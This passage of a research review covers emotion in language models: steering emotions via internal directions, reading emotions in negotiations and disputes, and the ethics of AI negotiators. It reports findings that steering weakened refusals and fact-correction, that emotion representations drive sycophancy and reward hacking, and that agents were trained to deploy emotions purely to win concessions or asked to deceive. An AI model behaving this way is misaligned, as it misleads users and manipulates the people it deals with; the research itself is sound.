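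Tak (2025), in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)*, makes the stronger claim that steering changes only the emotional framing and leaves facts and grammar intact. The experiments can't establish this because they measured which emotion label the model chose. The paper itself recommends testing steered models on standard language benchmarks for unintended damage.

### The side effects of steering

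The group's next study, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), did test for such damage. It compared several ways of making a model express an emotion or a personality trait. This time the researchers added directions that represented emotions and traits rather than appraisals. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the model's free text and judged whether it expressed the intended emotion. Human judges ranked the methods similarly on a sample of the texts. For the self-report, the model picked its current emotion from a list.

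| Method | Intended emotion in free text | Intended emotion in self-report | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, strong wording | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Further training on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Direction added at layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Direction added at all layers, large step | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |

Prompting gave the best overall results. Adding a direction at every layer could produce more emotional text, but at this strength the text was barely coherent. Changing only two middle layers worked much better, which fits the earlier finding about where emotion labels form. The rows also differ in the data used to find the directions, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference.

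Prompts controlled intensity less well than adding a direction did. Asking for a slight or an intense emotion changed the tone somewhat, but the intended emotion came through about equally often either way. Adding a direction allowed finer adjustments, because the emotion grew steadily with the amount added.

Steering also affected behaviour unrelated to tone. When steered towards joy, Llama 3.1 8B was more easily persuaded to answer requests it should refuse, whether the researchers used a prompt or an added direction. It was also less likely to correct a false statement in a question. Steering it towards anger made its language more toxic but its leaks of private information less likely. A cheerful tutoring program could therefore be less safe than a neutral one, and anyone who changes a model's emotional tone would need to repeat its safety tests. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test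 whether steering can correct the low-power profile. A correction that made a model more optimistic about what users can control might also have side effects.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also found internal representations of emotion concepts in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Too Categorical to be Human*, their experiments showed that these representations influence sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing what was intended). Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that such representations develop partly because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. The findings support Tak and colleagues' view that emotion representations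 affect what a model does, and extend it beyond small open models. But they concern emotion concepts, so they don't show whether Claude arrives at an emotion through appraisals.

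## How well do language models handle emotion in negotiations and disputes?

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly asked language models what people felt. In a negotiation, each side also responds to the emotions the other side shows, whether or not they are genuine. A buyer who looks disappointed with a price might get a discount even if she would happily have paid it. In his 2025 retrospective, Gratch writes that his Battleship experiments gave an early sign that expressed emotion is "often disconnected from underlying feelings", and that this theme has become prominent in his recent work. A program that negotiates therefore needs to predict both what a person feels and what that person's expression will lead the other side to believe.

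### Reverse appraisal

Reverse appraisal means inferring a person's goals from an event and the emotion they show in response. Gratch's doctoral student Celso de Melo developed the idea. He, Carnevale and colleagues tested it with the prisoner's dilemma in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014). In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

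Forty people each played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, who defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous move. For some players, Ethan smiled when both sides cooperated and showed regret when he had exploited the player. For the rest, the two expressions were swapped. People cooperated in 45% of rounds when the smile followed mutual cooperation and in 24% when it followed exploitation. Ethan's strategy and his two expressions were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the expressions implied about his goals. With so few players, the size of the effect is uncertain.

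Contagion, a simpler explanation in which a smile makes the other person happier and so more generous, doesn't by itself explain why the same smile led to less cooperation when it followed exploitation. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Ethan's smile with the sentence "I like this outcome" and his expression of regret with a statement that he disliked the outcome and blamed himself. The sentences changed people's expectations of Ethan in the same way as the faces did, which suggests that people had been using the faces to work out his appraisals.

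But expressions don't always change what people do. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions*, a later study of the same game, found that a partner's expressions strongly affected how players felt, while players' decisions depended on the partner's earlier choices. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* combines a partner's expressions and choices to explain how people estimate whether the partner is selfish or cooperative.

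Language models may help programs interpret expressions in context. Software that analyzes only the face would give Ethan's smile the same label whether he had just cooperated or cheated. Hill reports that Gratch, his student Bin Han and other colleagues added a language model's inferences about the situation to this kind of emotion recognition. They warned that language models tend to have an English-speaking perspective, which may make them worse at interpreting the emotions of people from other cultures.

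### Making an offer and judging satisfaction

In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, including Gratch, tested GPT-4 and several other models on 35 tasks drawn from four collections of negotiations between people. In one collection, two campers divide up food, water and firewood. Neither knows how much the other values each item, so to do well, each has to find out what the other is willing to give up. If a camper gets 5 points for each pack of food, 4 for water and 3 for firewood, then two packs of food, one of water and two of firewood are worth 20 points.

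GPT-4 averaged 81% on questions about the set-up and 65.3% on questions about the final deal. For comparison, a simple rule-based program could answer every question about the set-up, and an expert could answer nearly every question about the deal. Some of GPT-4's difficulty was with arithmetic. When the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, it scored nearly 100% on the calculation tasks they tried.

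GPT-4 did poorly at judging how people felt about the negotiation. Its ratings of a person's satisfaction with the deal correlated at only about 0.3 with the person's own ratings, and it sometimes classified satisfied people as dissatisfied. The correlation was 0.39 for judgements about the partner's feelings. GPT-4 also underestimated how much people liked each other, often predicting a neutral or slightly positive attitude when the partner had reported strong liking.

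Five experts, including some of the researchers, then scored replies written by people and by the models from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well a reply fitted the conversation) and strategy (how well it served the negotiator's goals).

| Negotiation | Coherence: people | Coherence: GPT-4 | Strategy: people | Strategy: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping supplies | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 3.24 |
| Books, hats and balls | 4.50 | 4.47 | 4.39 | 4.04 |

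The only statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and people was in strategy in the negotiation over books, hats and balls. GPT-4 could therefore write a sensible next message without being able to tell how satisfied someone was. This may be because the prompt listed what each item was worth to the model's side and the conversation gave clues about the partner's priorities, but satisfaction also depends on what a person had hoped for, which they may never have mentioned. Tak and Gratch's view of GPT-4 as an "average observer" would fit this result, though human readers might also struggle to judge satisfaction from these conversations.

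Language models can also write good replies and still negotiate badly. In one negotiation over camping supplies, a camper offered to give up all the firewood because they were good at making fires, but the models did not use this in their counter-offers. The models also tended to accept unfair offers, and changing the prompts didn't easily fix this. As conversations went on, GPT-4 got better at identifying its partner's priorities but worse at recalling its own.

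### The disputed jersey

Gratch's group then studied disputes, which differ from deals because the two sides already have a relationship that has gone wrong. A car buyer who can't agree on a price can visit another dealer, but a customer who received the wrong item has to deal with the seller who sent it. Earlier research found that anger tends to win concessions in deals but provoke retaliation in disputes. A possible reason, based on reverse appraisal, is that anger in a deal may mean an offer is too low, which the other side can fix, while anger in a dispute may mean the other side is to blame, which they are likely to deny.

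*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of disputes that people acted out by text chat. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for their sick nephew and received a different one. The seller believes the listing never promised a Bryant jersey and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. Before the chat, participants divided 100 points among four goals: the refund, an apology, the removal of the other side's review and what happened to their own review. The points determined a bonus of up to $3, while walking away earned a fixed $0.70.

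One dispute begins over money, becomes an argument about honesty, and then turns into an exchange of threats. The seller offers $50 for the returned jersey, but the buyer wants a full refund of the $75 price and says they have a screenshot of the listing. The seller replies that a real Bryant jersey would have cost at least $3,900 and accuses the buyer of lying. The buyer threatens to publish the screenshot, the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud, and the buyer threatens to go to the attorney general. The seller then walks away.

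Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 of these disputes between people. Of these, 19% ended without agreement, compared with 3% of the camping negotiations. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the emotions in each message. It divided a total weight of 1 among anger, joy, fear, surprise, compassion, sadness and neutral, taking earlier messages into account. They compared its ratings with those of T5, an older language model that others had trained to label emotions in tweets. T5 gave each message a single label without considering the other messages. When one participant complained that the other wouldn't look at their proof, T5 labelled the message as joy, while GPT-4o gave the most weight to anger.

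The table shows how strongly each model's ratings correlated with the frustration that participants reported afterwards.

| Recognised emotion | GPT-4o | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.544 | 0.294 |
| Joy | −0.357 | −0.326 |
| Fear | 0.360 | 0.026 |
| Sadness | 0.162 | 0.053 |

Participants reported whether each side had expressed frustration, so the correlations show that GPT-4o could detect expressions that participants had noticed, but not necessarily what they had felt.

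The researchers separately used the average emotion ratings from each conversation to predict how participants felt about the outcome, the fairness of the process, their relationship with the other side and themselves. On average, T5's ratings explained 11% of the variation in these feelings, and GPT-4o's explained 27%. GPT-4o did best on buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship, explaining over 40% of the variation. Most of the improvement came from replacing T5 with GPT-4o. Adding the earlier messages and the labels for compassion and neutral helped only slightly.

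By comparison, recognised anger explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction in the camping negotiations. Emotion may explain more in disputes because it is stronger there, but the earlier research also used T5, a weaker model, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

These predictions worked better in some countries than in others. Hale and colleagues fitted a model to half of the disputes between Americans. It explained 24% of the variation in the remaining American disputes, 14% in disputes between Mexicans and 5% in disputes between South Africans. GPT-4o may have misread emotions in some countries, or expressing an emotion may have had different effects there.

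### How anger spreads

Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, whether or not the dispute ended in agreement. In disputes that failed, sellers responded with anger and the buyers became angrier still. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calmer and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also expressed more compassion at the beginning, and buyers responded in kind.

Because these differences appeared almost immediately after the first exchange, Rakshit and colleagues suggest that AI agents could recognise an escalating dispute early and intervene. In the group's earlier research, a language model intervened more often in disputes that ended without agreement, and crowd workers rated its messages more highly than those written by novices.

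But an agent that can predict a bad outcome may not be able to prevent it. A seller may write kindly because they have already decided to offer a refund, so persuading a stubborn seller to sound kinder might change nothing. Or both people may care most about the refund, which would make them angrier and also make agreement harder. The predictions of participants' feelings also used whole conversations, including any angry messages sent after the talks had broken down, while an agent that steps in early would have only the opening messages. Researchers could test whether such an agent helps by randomly assigning some pairs to receive its advice and comparing how often pairs with and without it reach agreement.

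### Models that bargain with each other

Other researchers, without Gratch, have since studied emotion in negotiations where language models play both sides. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues at Gratch's former university had four models act out the jersey dispute 250 times each, with personalities and priorities similar to those of the human participants. All four models expressed more anger than people did. People averaged 0.286 on a measure of total anger, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.183 higher and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.367 higher.

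The models also differed in how often they walked away. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes, but Claude almost never did, although it was the angriest. Among people, disputes with more frustration were more likely to fail. An AI mediator that works well on simulated disputes might therefore fail with real people, whose anger may have different consequences.

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, studied ordinary deals instead, with five models bargaining over 350 products. The prompts gave the buyer and seller one of five emotions or left them neutral. Angry buyers reached a deal 0.39% of the time, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy ones. These rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer had less money than the seller could accept.

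Sellers lowered their prices quickly for angry buyers, which resembles the effect of anger in deals between people, but 87% of the negotiations with angry buyers ended in rejection. Happy buyers made more deals than fearful ones but got an average discount of 10%, compared with 17% for fearful buyers. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may respond differently.

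Warmth also helped in a tournament organised by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, in which people wrote and refined prompts for AI negotiators (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (2026) reports that the tournament included more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better overall. Aggressive agents sometimes got good terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to fail to reach one. The prompts probably differed in other ways too, so warmth may not account for all of the advantage.

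Anger might help at one point in a negotiation and ruin it at another, so using the same emotion throughout is a crude tactic. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose an emotion for each message. They collected 8,000 negotiations between larger models in each of four settings, including debt collection, with emotions chosen at random. From these, one part of the system learned which of 28 emotion labels to use at each point. It received a higher reward when the other side conceded more than its own side did, with a bonus for reaching agreement and a penalty for failing to. Another part learned to express the chosen emotion in words.

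The system did substantially worse overall when the researchers removed the emotion labels. It is an extreme case of what Gratch describes, because it selects expressions only for their effect on the other side, not to reflect a feeling. Its opponents were also language models, so the results don't show how well these tactics would work on people.

### Letting a machine negotiate

*The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators* (Gratch, 2021), written before chatbots became popular, describes programs that detect, mimic and take advantage of human psychology. These programs can spot inexperienced negotiators' mistakes, which makes them useful for teaching, but they can also influence the outcome of a negotiation. Gratch's group has worked on training female physicians to negotiate, in response to pay gaps in medicine.

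Gratch's main ethical concern is how delegating to a machine changes people's behaviour. In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) compare it with acting through another person, such as a lawyer or an employee. Research on organisations suggests that people who act indirectly may show less concern for those affected while believing they are behaving ethically. They also receive less blame and expect less retaliation. Personal AI assistants could let many more people act indirectly. Users can decide what the assistant should achieve and how it should behave, including whether it may lie, and they may avoid some of the social and legal checks on a human negotiator.

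*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), which Gratch co-authored, reports that people with little negotiating experience were more willing to accept deception when an agent would do it for them. According to the British Psychological Society, negotiating against a tough agent also made people more willing to use deceptive tactics, even though the agent had not deceived them, while a fair agent made them less willing. Whether the agent displayed pleasant or unpleasant emotions made no difference, as USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) also reports.

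In *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, Gratch (2023) suggests that guilt and politeness restrain people when they negotiate face to face, but less so when they negotiate through an AI. He reports that people are then more likely to tell the AI to deceive and emotionally manipulate the other side. But the 2020 study asked people which tactics they would use in future, and they might behave differently in a real negotiation.

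A later study, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and not involving Gratch, measured cheating directly. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the institute's *Tempted to cheat?* that 5% of people cheated when they did a task themselves. Over 80% cheated when they could give a machine a vague goal such as maximising profit. Cheating was less common when people had to give the machine explicit rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. These results support Gratch and Fast's argument. They also suggest that an assistant that makes users state which tactics they allow might lead to less dishonesty than one that lets them simply ask for the best deal.

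The people on the other side of a negotiation also face risks. Kwon and colleagues warn of manipulation and discrimination, and recommend being open about what a system can do, getting proper consent and continuing to monitor the system. Rakshit and colleagues point out that someone could use their findings to make a conflict worse. A program that can recognise which messages calm a dispute could also identify those that inflame it. Rakshit and colleagues also warn that a system might wrongly label members of some groups as angry and treat them unfairly. They found little sign of systematic misclassification by gender or culture, but the poor predictions for South African disputes are a reason to check GPT-4o's ratings against those of local readers before using it as a mediator there.
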